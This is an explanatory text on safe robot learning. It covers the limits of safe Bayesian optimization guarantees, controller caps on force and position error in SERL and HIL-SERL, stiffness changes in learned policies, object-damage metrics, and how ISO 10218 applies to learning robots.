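The program can judge an untried setting only by assuming that scores change gradually between settings. In the one-gain example, the length scale $\ell$ sets how gradual that change is assumed to be. Doubling $\ell$ from 1 to 2 would let the robot jump from 2.0 to 2.6 instead of 2.3 on its second trial, based on the same measurement.

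The formal proofs depend on a limit on how sharply the score can vary. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that a limit that is too low can permit unsafe trials, while one that is too high makes the program overly cautious. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers cannot currently derive the usual form of this limit from what they know about a machine, and wrong values led to safety violations in numerical experiments.

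*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that every known implementation of SafeOpt had replaced the proven bounds with rules of thumb, which in general void the guarantee. The drone experiments, for example, fixed $\beta$ at 2, which Berkenkamp and colleagues say roughly limits the risk in each trial, not over the whole series. The drone's clean record is therefore evidence that the method can work in practice, but the theorem did not guarantee that record.

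*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the limit from data and proves that the resulting method is safe. This is an improvement, but the proof still has to assume that the score belongs to a certain class of smooth functions, because trials in a region where the score changes gradually cannot rule out a sharp drop just outside it.

Contact creates such cliffs. A ring slides onto the peg at one angle and jams at a slightly steeper one. Berkenkamp and colleagues say their kind of safe learning is generally impossible in such discontinuous systems without further assumptions.

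Using contact force as the safety measure makes this worse. Every trial in free air measures zero force, so the model predicts with increasing confidence that the next setting will produce none either. For a task where the arm should avoid an obstacle, distance to the obstacle is a much better measure because it shrinks gradually before contact. It doesn't suit placing a ring on a peg, because the two have to touch.

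#### Noise

The proofs assume that the engineer knows how large the noise is and that extreme errors are rare. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used their judgement to set the noise estimate at 10% of the first controller's cost.

Another problem is that the guarantee applies to the score without noise. If the noise comes only from the sensors, a setting with a safe score gives a safe trial. But the drone's sensors were accurate, and most of its noise came from small differences in where each flight began, which change the flight itself. Suppose an arm passes a glass with an average clearance of 1 cm, which varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The average is safe, but the arm hits the glass in about 2.3% of trials, so it has about a 50% chance of hitting the glass at least once in thirty trials. An engineer can allow for this by requiring a larger average clearance.

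#### Few dimensions

A grid with 100 values per gain has 10,000 settings for two gains and a million for three. The PR2's first controller had 23,100 parameters, far too many for SafeOpt to search directly. Finding the region of attraction on a grid of states is difficult for the same reason. A pendulum's state takes two numbers to describe, but a seven-jointed arm's takes 14, and even ten values for each would give 100 trillion grid points.

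One remedy is to model the score as a sum of parts that each depend on only a few gains, as *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) does. This suits machines in which each gain interacts strongly with only a few others.

Another option is to tune a few settings that determine all the gains. This would suit the PR2's hold, since a stiffness setting and a few others generated the whole controller. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) tuned a simulated Franka arm through two LQR weights over 200 trials. The highest rewards were in the region with the lowest safety margins. When that happens, the recommended setting is also one of the least tolerant of errors in the assumptions, so an engineer may prefer to deploy a slightly slower one.

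## Contact with objects and people, and limits set outside the learner

A robot arm can learn to reach without touching anything, but most of its useful work, such as putting a ring on a peg, involves pressing, gripping, sliding or wiping. The forces in these tasks depend on things that a cautious first controller has no information about, so engineers add limits outside the learning program. These limits apply whatever the policy has learned.

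### What changes at the moment of contact

Suppose an arm's position controller, which acts like a spring, has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, and the policy commands a point 2 cm below the surface of a rigid table. The gripper stops at the surface and presses with 500 × 0.02 = 10 newtons, about the weight of a 1 kg bag of sugar. At 5,000 newtons per metre, the same command presses with 100 newtons. Trials in which the gripper never touches the table would not reveal this tenfold difference, because both controllers take the gripper to nearly the same place in free air.

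The first blow depends much more on speed than on the controller's stiffness. If a gripper that feels like a mass $m$ hits a surface of stiffness $k_s$ at speed $v$, the force peaks at about

$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{m\,k_s}$$

When the 2.6 kg gripper from an earlier example hits a fairly hard surface with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, the contact force peaks at 18 newtons if the gripper is moving at 5 cm per second and at 180 newtons if it is moving at 50 cm per second. The peak comes about 11 milliseconds after first contact. A policy that sends twenty commands a second may not send its next one for another 39 milliseconds.

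Assembly also requires precise positioning. A part with 0.1 mm of clearance can tilt by about 1.1° when it is 5 mm into its hole, but by only 0.3° at 20 mm. Beyond the limit for its depth, the part binds on both sides, and pushing harder increases the friction holding it. A policy that has learned to push through light resistance can therefore jam the part a few millimetres further in.

The right force may lie in a narrow range. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to push a memory card into a motherboard. Slightly too much force could tilt the card in the gripper, and too little could leave it partly inserted.

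Difficulties like these kept much of this learning in simulation. In *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues used three small robots as fingers to push a cylinder to changing targets. They trained the policy in simulation, as they said most researchers did "in the absence of an automatic way to generate safe exploration controllers". To make the simulator accurate enough, they first had the real fingers touch, push and slide the cylinder, and estimated friction and contact softness from the recordings. The PR2's hold was a kind of automatic exploration controller, but only for an arm moving in free air.

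### What joint angles and masses leave out

The PR2's first controller worked from the arm's joint angles and speeds and a rough inertia for each joint. Those numbers can be the same in a harmless scene and a dangerous one. They leave out at least four things:

- A held load. In an earlier example, a 300-gram object made the arm sag by 7 cm. If the object slips out of the gripper, the spring throws the arm back up by at least that distance, perhaps into a shelf.
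- A fragile or spillable object. An egg and a rubber ball of the same weight give the same readings until the egg breaks.
- A person's hand. If someone pushes the gripper 10 cm aside, the controller treats this as a position error. At 500 N/m it pushes back with 50 newtons.
- An object that has moved since the last trial. If a mug now stands 5 cm further to the left, the arm still starts from the same joint angles, and torques that were safe a minute ago may knock the mug over.

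A camera can show the mug and perhaps the hand, but this doesn't help an untrained policy, which hasn't learned to react to them. A camera also can't show how much a closed carton weighs, and a force sensor detects contact only after it has begun.

### Limits on torque, speed and workspace

The simplest limit set outside the learner is a cap on each motor's torque. But a cap that lets an arm lift a 3 kg object also lets the empty arm press down with about 29 newtons, the weight of that object. A torque cap low enough to protect an egg would prevent a strong arm from doing many ordinary jobs.

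A speed cap limits the force of the initial impact. At 25 cm per second, the 2.6 kg gripper would hit the surface described above with a peak force of about 90 newtons. But a gripper already resting on an egg can crush it while hardly moving, so a speed cap does not replace a force cap.

Workspace limits keep the gripper inside a box, or each joint inside a range. They protect walls, cameras and the edge of a table well, but not the peg, which has to be inside the box for the robot to reach it. A box around the gripper also leaves the elbow free to hit something. The box has to match the scene too. If its floor is 3 mm below the real tabletop, a 5,000 N/m controller can still press on the table with 15 newtons.

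A limit can also remove a means of recovery. The small, four-legged Open Ant can keep walking after it rolls onto its back, but Lupu and colleagues say this requires the full knee range of 70° in either direction. For one of their learning algorithms, they restricted the knees to a 20° range, which made walking easier to learn from scratch but probably ruled out walking upside down.

### Capping the gap between commanded and actual position

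Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, offer a limit designed for contact. SERL is free software for training robot arms on real hardware. Its policy sends a target position ten times a second, and a fast controller turns the target into forces a thousand times a second:

$$F = k_p\,e + k_d\,\dot e + F_{\text{ff}} + F_{\text{cor}}$$

Here $e$ is the gap between the commanded and actual positions, $k_p$ is the stiffness and $k_d$ is the damping. $F_{\text{ff}}$ is any extra force added directly, and $F_{\text{cor}}$ corrects for forces caused by the arm's own motion. The fast controller keeps the gap within a limit $\Delta$. If the policy sets a target farther away than that, the controller moves the target closer to the gripper.

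With a stiffness of 5,000 N/m and a limit of 2 mm, the spring presses on the table with at most 10 newtons, even if the policy commands a point 2 cm or 20 cm below the surface. The soft controller in the first example presses with the same force, but the capped controller is more accurate. If friction holds the gripper back with 5 newtons, a 500 N/m controller stops 1 cm short of its target, while the capped one stops only 1 mm short. Luo and colleagues give this loss of accuracy as their reason for not simply lowering the stiffness. In their circuit-board task, a controller that is too stiff might bend fragile pins, and one that is too soft might be slow to move the part into position.

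#### Why the cap belongs in the fast controller

An engineer could instead limit how far each of the policy's commands may move the target. If a delicate connector needs a limit of 0.1 mm and the policy sends ten commands a second, the gripper could move only 1 mm per second, and a 10 cm approach would take 100 seconds. The fast controller applies the same limit a hundred times during each command, so the target can keep advancing as the arm moves. In principle, the gripper can then move 1 cm per command and finish the approach in one second.

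When contact stops the gripper, its target has to stop too. In Luo and colleagues' recordings from a Franka Panda arm, the controller held the target back when the policy commanded the gripper to continue into a hard surface, but it did not interfere with a fast movement through free air.

The calculation somewhat overstates how easily the arm can move in free space. At a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, a gap of 0.1 mm between the commanded and actual positions produces only 0.5 N, which may not overcome the friction in the joints. A very delicate task may therefore need a tight cap on the gap near the part and a looser one during the approach.

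#### How firm the force limit is

The cap on the gap limits the combined force of the spring and damper to

$$k_p\,\Delta + 2\,k_d\,\Delta\,f$$

where $f$ is the number of control steps per second. The second term covers the worst case, in which the gap swings from one extreme to the other in a single step. With a damping of 100 N·s/m, a 2 mm cap and a thousand steps per second, it comes to 400 newtons, forty times the spring's share. Such a swing is unlikely, because the software smooths the policy's targets before they reach the fast controller. Still, an engineer who needs a guaranteed limit cannot rely on the 10-newton figure alone.

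The formula also leaves out $F_{\text{ff}}$, so any force added directly comes on top of the limit. It doesn't account for the momentum of a moving arm either, so the cap prevents the robot from pressing hard on the table, but the force of the initial impact still depends on the arm's speed.

#### Results

Using the SERL software, a robot learned three tasks from 20 human demonstrations each, followed by practice. Inserting a circuit-board component took 20 minutes of training, and routing a cable through a clip took 31. Moving an object between two bins took 105 minutes because the robot also had to learn to put the object back. Each final policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts. Policies trained only to imitate 100 demonstrations succeeded about a tenth as often on the circuit board and a fifth as often with the cable. Researchers at the University of Washington set up the software on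 their own arm in under three hours. After 19 minutes of training, the arm inserted a 3D-printed peg in 100 out of 100 attempts.

Luo and colleagues call the cap crucial for learning tasks with contact. This is plausible, but they compare SERL with imitation learning and with results from earlier systems, not with SERL without the cap. They also don't count bent pins or damaged boards. Their results show that a robot can learn precise contact tasks with the cap in place, but not how much damage the cap prevents.

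### Adding a person who can take over

HIL-SERL, SERL's successor, keeps the cap for contact tasks and adds a person who briefly takes control with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is heading toward a bad state. The program learns from these corrections. The person's commands replace the policy's, so in contact tasks they go through the same capped controller, which puts the same limit on how hard the spring can press.

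Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL on tasks such as assembling a shelf, fitting a car dashboard and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Most took between one and two and a half hours, and the belt took six. Each policy then succeeded in all 100 test attempts. On three tasks, the researchers also tested what happened without the human help:

| Task | Full system | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | No demonstrations or corrections |
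|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Fitting a dashboard panel | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Corrections made a large difference in the first two tasks. The third task is a poor test of corrections because the researchers found it difficult and undesirable to intervene while the robot was flipping the object.

After the robot had practised on a motherboard and then assembled it, the computer started up, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that training did not harm the delicate parts. This is better evidence about damage than a success rate, since a bent pin might have stopped the computer from starting. But it comes from only one computer, and there is no count of parts damaged along the way.

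The fastest tasks had the least protection. When flipping the object or whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the policy commanded forces directly, without the cap on position error, and a person could not usefully intervene. This was acceptable with a toy tower but would not be for learning to toss a kitchen knife into a drawer.

#### What a person can and cannot prevent

A person who needs a quarter of a second to react is too slow to save a glass 1 cm from a moving gripper. But if a cap already limits the pressing force to 10 newtons, the same person may react in time to save a jar that the gripper is pushing toward the edge of a shelf. The cap protects against contact that happens too fast for the person to stop, while the person can watch for dangers that a force limit doesn't prevent, such as the jar falling.

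Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long corrections that carry the robot all the way to success, especially early in training. The critic then overestimates how good the robot's situation is, and training can become unstable. They recommend brief, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. An operator protecting an expensive object may instead want to give longer corrections and allow less exploration.

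Pressing a stop button is simpler than correcting a motion, but stopping is not always safe. An arm that freezes while pouring may go on pouring, and one that locks its joints while pinching a finger keeps pinching it. For such cases, the engineer has to decide in advance whether the arm should freeze, go limp or back away.

More recent work still mainly measures how much help the robot needs. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the critic's estimates around the actions people take when they correct the robot. It compares this method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks with a UR5e arm, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. It measures success without help, the amount of human intervention and speed. A policy that needs fewer corrections is probably safer, but an operator might not intervene over a scratch or a hard knock if the robot is about to succeed.

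### Why soft gains do not make a soft robot

Bronars and colleagues show that giving the controller low stiffness may not protect fragile objects once a policy has learned to react to what it observes.

One policy was trained on a soft controller and rewarded for holding a pose while random forces pushed the arm. Another was trained on a controller 32 times as stiff, but rewarded for yielding smoothly. When each arm was then pushed and its movement measured, the arm with the soft controller was about five times as stiff as the other. The learned reactions had therefore changed the ratio of the two arms' stiffness by a factor of roughly 32 × 5 = 160.

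A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose someone pushes the gripper a distance $d$ from its goal, and the policy responds by moving its target $c\,d$ to the other side of the goal. The controller's spring now stretches across both distances, and the force is

$$F = k_p\,(1 + c)\,d$$

With $k_p$ = 500 N/m and $c$ = 9, the arm pushes back as hard as a 5,000 N/m controller with a fixed target.

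The force can also grow over time. Suppose a table blocks the gripper and the policy keeps commanding another 2 mm downward, ten times a second. If each command starts from the previous target, the target is 10 cm below the surface after five seconds, and even the soft controller presses with 50 newtons. If each command starts from the gripper's actual position, the target stays 2 mm below the surface and the force stays at 1 newton. SERL's commands start from the actual position. Its cap would also work if they started from the previous target, because it limits the gap between the target and the actual position, whatever the cause.

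Low stiffness is therefore most useful at the beginning of training, before the policy has learned to press against objects. After that, an engineer who wants a gentle arm has to limit the force separately or reward gentle behaviour. It is also worth pushing the trained arm carefully with a handheld tool to find out how stiff it has become.

#### Choosing gains for learning

Bronars and colleagues argue that engineers should choose gains mainly for how well the robot learns with them. For policies that imitate demonstrations, low stiffness with high damping worked best in all six simulated tasks. Policies with these gains succeeded in 85% of attempts at stacking blocks, compared with 39% for other gains. For hanging up a mug, the success rates were 62% and 41%.

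The explanation is that a soft, heavily damped controller weakens the effect of the policy's mistakes. If the policy's commands contain random errors of strength $\sigma^2$, the resulting variance in position is

$$\text{Var}[\delta q] = \frac{\sigma^2 k_p}{2\,k_d}$$

Halving the stiffness and doubling the damping cuts the variance to a quarter. The policies on soft controllers made larger errors in predicting the demonstrator's commands, but those errors moved the arm less. Soft, damped gains also performed better in a test on a real Franka arm, which used 100 new demonstrations for each of four gain settings.

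Twelve people pushed a box with a remote-controlled robot in 1,297 trials to test whether soft gains make it harder to give demonstrations. They did not know which gains they had. Once they had adjusted how strongly the robot responded to their input, they did at least as well with soft, damped gains as with stiff ones. However, the robots in several large public collections of demonstrations appear to have used stiff gains.

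Reinforcement learning was less sensitive to the controller's gains. Bronars and colleagues found successful policies at every extreme of stiffness and damping, provided they retuned other settings, such as the size of the policy's commands. This suggests that an engineer can choose soft gains for safety without making the task unlearnable. But the tests were in simulation and measured success, so they don't show which gains cause the least damage while the robot is learning.

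When policies moved from simulation to the real arm, stiff gains with high damping turned small simulator errors into rapid shaking, even though the controller was steady when it followed smooth commands. Across all the gains tested, the share of runs with shaking fell from 21.8% at 100 commands a second to 5.0% at ten. Slower commands are an easy remedy, but they give the policy less chance to react to contact.

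High damping is also a drawback in contact. If a person pushes the arm at 25 cm per second, a damper of 100 N·s/m resists with 25 newtons, however soft the spring is. "Compliant" gains that are good for imitation can therefore still make the arm feel heavy to a person who has to push it away quickly.

Some systems let the learner choose the robot's stiffness. In *SRL-VIC*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that adjusts stiffness as the robot moves through a maze in contact with its surroundings. Beforehand, they trained one network to estimate the risk of each action and another, the recovery network, to suggest a safer action when the risk was high. The full system balanced safety and task success better than versions without the recovery network or the adjustable stiffness. This is a sensible way to make the robot gentler when the task requires it, but it still needs a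 fixed limit outside the learner because both the stiffness and the risk estimate are learned.

### A robot built to survive random actions

If the danger is mainly to the robot, engineers can build a tougher one, as Lupu and colleagues did with the Open Ant. They calculated that each knee needs 0.66 newton-metres to support the robot on two bent legs, and chose motors that can supply 0.82 continuously. The cheaper version needs 0.54 but its motors can supply only 0.28, which explains the overheating described earlier. The joint limits and the shape of the body also keep the legs from hitting the body or each other, whatever the policy commands.

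Even so, the robot kept breaking during development. Besides the worn feet and cracked housings, a hip cover fractured and the outer shell cracked. In one learning run a leg broke off, possibly because a screw was missing, but the team repaired it within ten minutes and continued the run. They also reinforced the weak parts, gave the feet rubbery socks and fitted heat sinks to the knee motors.

Cheap 3D-printed legs and quick repairs are a reasonable way to deal with wear when only the robot can be damaged. The Open Ant costs about $2,200 in parts and walks in an empty arena, where its most common emergency is getting tangled in its own cables. The same approach helps much less with an arm in a kitchen, because a tougher arm can survive a collision that breaks a wine glass, and oversized motors make the collision worse.

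### Counting damage to objects

Protecting the glass requires some estimate of what breaks it. The damage meter of Balaji and colleagues gives each simulated object its own tolerance. At each time step, the program splits the contact forces into a part along the object's acceleration, $F_\parallel$, and a part across it, $F_\perp$. The first is large when something knocks the object, the second when something squeezes it in place. Mechanical damage is then

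$$d = \Lambda\,\max\left(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - \mathcal{E},\; 0\right)$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the load the object tolerates, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage accumulates above that load. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ let an engineer treat knocks and squeezes differently, because a paper cup, for example, survives a fall better than a firm grip.

Suppose a jar tolerates 20 newtons, with both weights equal to 1 and $\Lambda$ equal to 0.01. The 500 N/m controller from the first example presses with 10 newtons and never harms it. The 5,000 N/m controller presses with 100 newtons and removes 0.8 health points per step. After seven steps, the jar falls below 95 points out of 100, the level that Balaji and colleagues require for safe completion in their training experiments.

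Their results show that a policy's success rate can be far higher than its rate of safe success. A policy trained to imitate all their demonstrations wiped a countertop in every attempt, but did so safely in only 35%. Nvidia's GR00T succeeded in lighting wood in 60% of attempts, but never safely. In one test, however, it moved an object from the counter to the microwave in 20% of attempts, each time without damage.

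Adding a damage penalty to the reward helped, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Training method | Safe completion before | Safe completion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving a cereal box | Steering the policy's random input | 13% | 33% |
| Moving a cup of water | Fine-tuning the policy itself | 20% | 100% |

The first method, developed by Wagenmaker and colleagues, can choose only among motions that the original policy can produce, and that policy learned from people who could not see the damage meter. That may be why two thirds of attempts still failed to shelve the cereal box safely. But the tasks also differ, so the table can't show which method is better. If each figure comes from 30 attempts, as in the team's imitation tests, safe attempts with the cereal box rose from four to ten, and chance could account for some of that increase.

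Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the meter's formulas approximate real breakage and that people have to enter the tolerance of each part by hand. They suggest that language models could supply many of these values. A wrong value could lead to damage, since a policy that has learned to stay just under 20 newtons will break a jar that tolerates 15.

The damage meter would be useful for testing limits set outside the learner, although a damage penalty is not itself such a limit. Researchers could train the same policy with a soft controller, a stiff one and a capped one, and compare how many eggs break with each.

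### What industrial safety standards require

Factories already have rules for robots that touch people. ISO (2025) sets them out in ISO 10218-2, the part of its industrial robot standard that deals with complete installations. The new edition replaces one from 2011 and incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, the specification with the rough estimate of a robot's mass mentioned earlier. It covers three ways for people and robots to share a space:

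- In hand-guided control, a person moves the robot directly.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps a protective distance from people, which depends on how fast they and the robot are moving.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only within limits on the contact.

Robots that use power and force limiting usually work without safety fences, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety. The people who set up the robot must assess the risk of each possible contact and check that it stays within limits for the human body. An annex to the standard gives limits for quasi-static contact, which is a steady press or pinch, and transient contact, which is a brief blow from which the person can recoil. ISO classes the annex as informative, meaning that it offers guidance and is not itself a requirement. The 2016 specification limited the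 force on a hand to 140 newtons in quasi-static contact and 280 newtons in transient contact. It also limited pressure, because 100 newtons can do more harm through a screwdriver than through a flat pad.

Force limits that protect a hand may be too high for a fragile object. A hen's egg typically breaks at 30 to 40 newtons, so a robot could stay well within the limit for a hand and still crush every egg it picks up. The standard is meant to protect the people who work around the robot, so the engineer has to set the limits for objects.

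ISO also sets requirements for emergency stops, protective stops, motion limits and speed-limit monitoring, including how reliable these functions must be. A person triggers the emergency stop, while a protective stop can be automatic, for instance when someone steps through a light curtain. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, now divides robots into two classes, and Class I robots face lower reliability requirements than the rest. Part 1 also specifies how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*.

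#### Whether they cover a robot that is still learning

ISO's list of the main changes in part 2 includes cybersecurity but not machine learning, and no heading in the table of contents mentions learning or AI. The standard does not appear to forbid robots from learning, but it has no separate procedure for a robot whose behaviour changes after every trial.

Its general approach still applies. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" and explains that only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the robot, the object it handles and the task program. The introduction contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. By this reasoning, a force limit does not by itself make it safe to let a robot arm learn with a knife.

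Learning makes validation harder because it changes the task program. Engineers can instead validate the fixed limits and assume the policy will behave as badly as those limits allow. They would test the hardest blow that the speed and force limits permit at every place where the arm could trap a hand. If the limits hold in those tests, a bad policy update cannot make contact worse than what was tested. Engineers would have to repeat the assessment if the learner could pick up a new tool, change its own force limit or reach a new part of the workspace.

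Most research on household robots falls outside ISO 10218. Part 1 does not apply where children or other members of the public have access, and the excluded examples in iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2025) include service robots and consumer products. An arm that would be covered while learning to stack boxes in a factory would no longer be covered if it were learning to shelve cereal in a family kitchen.
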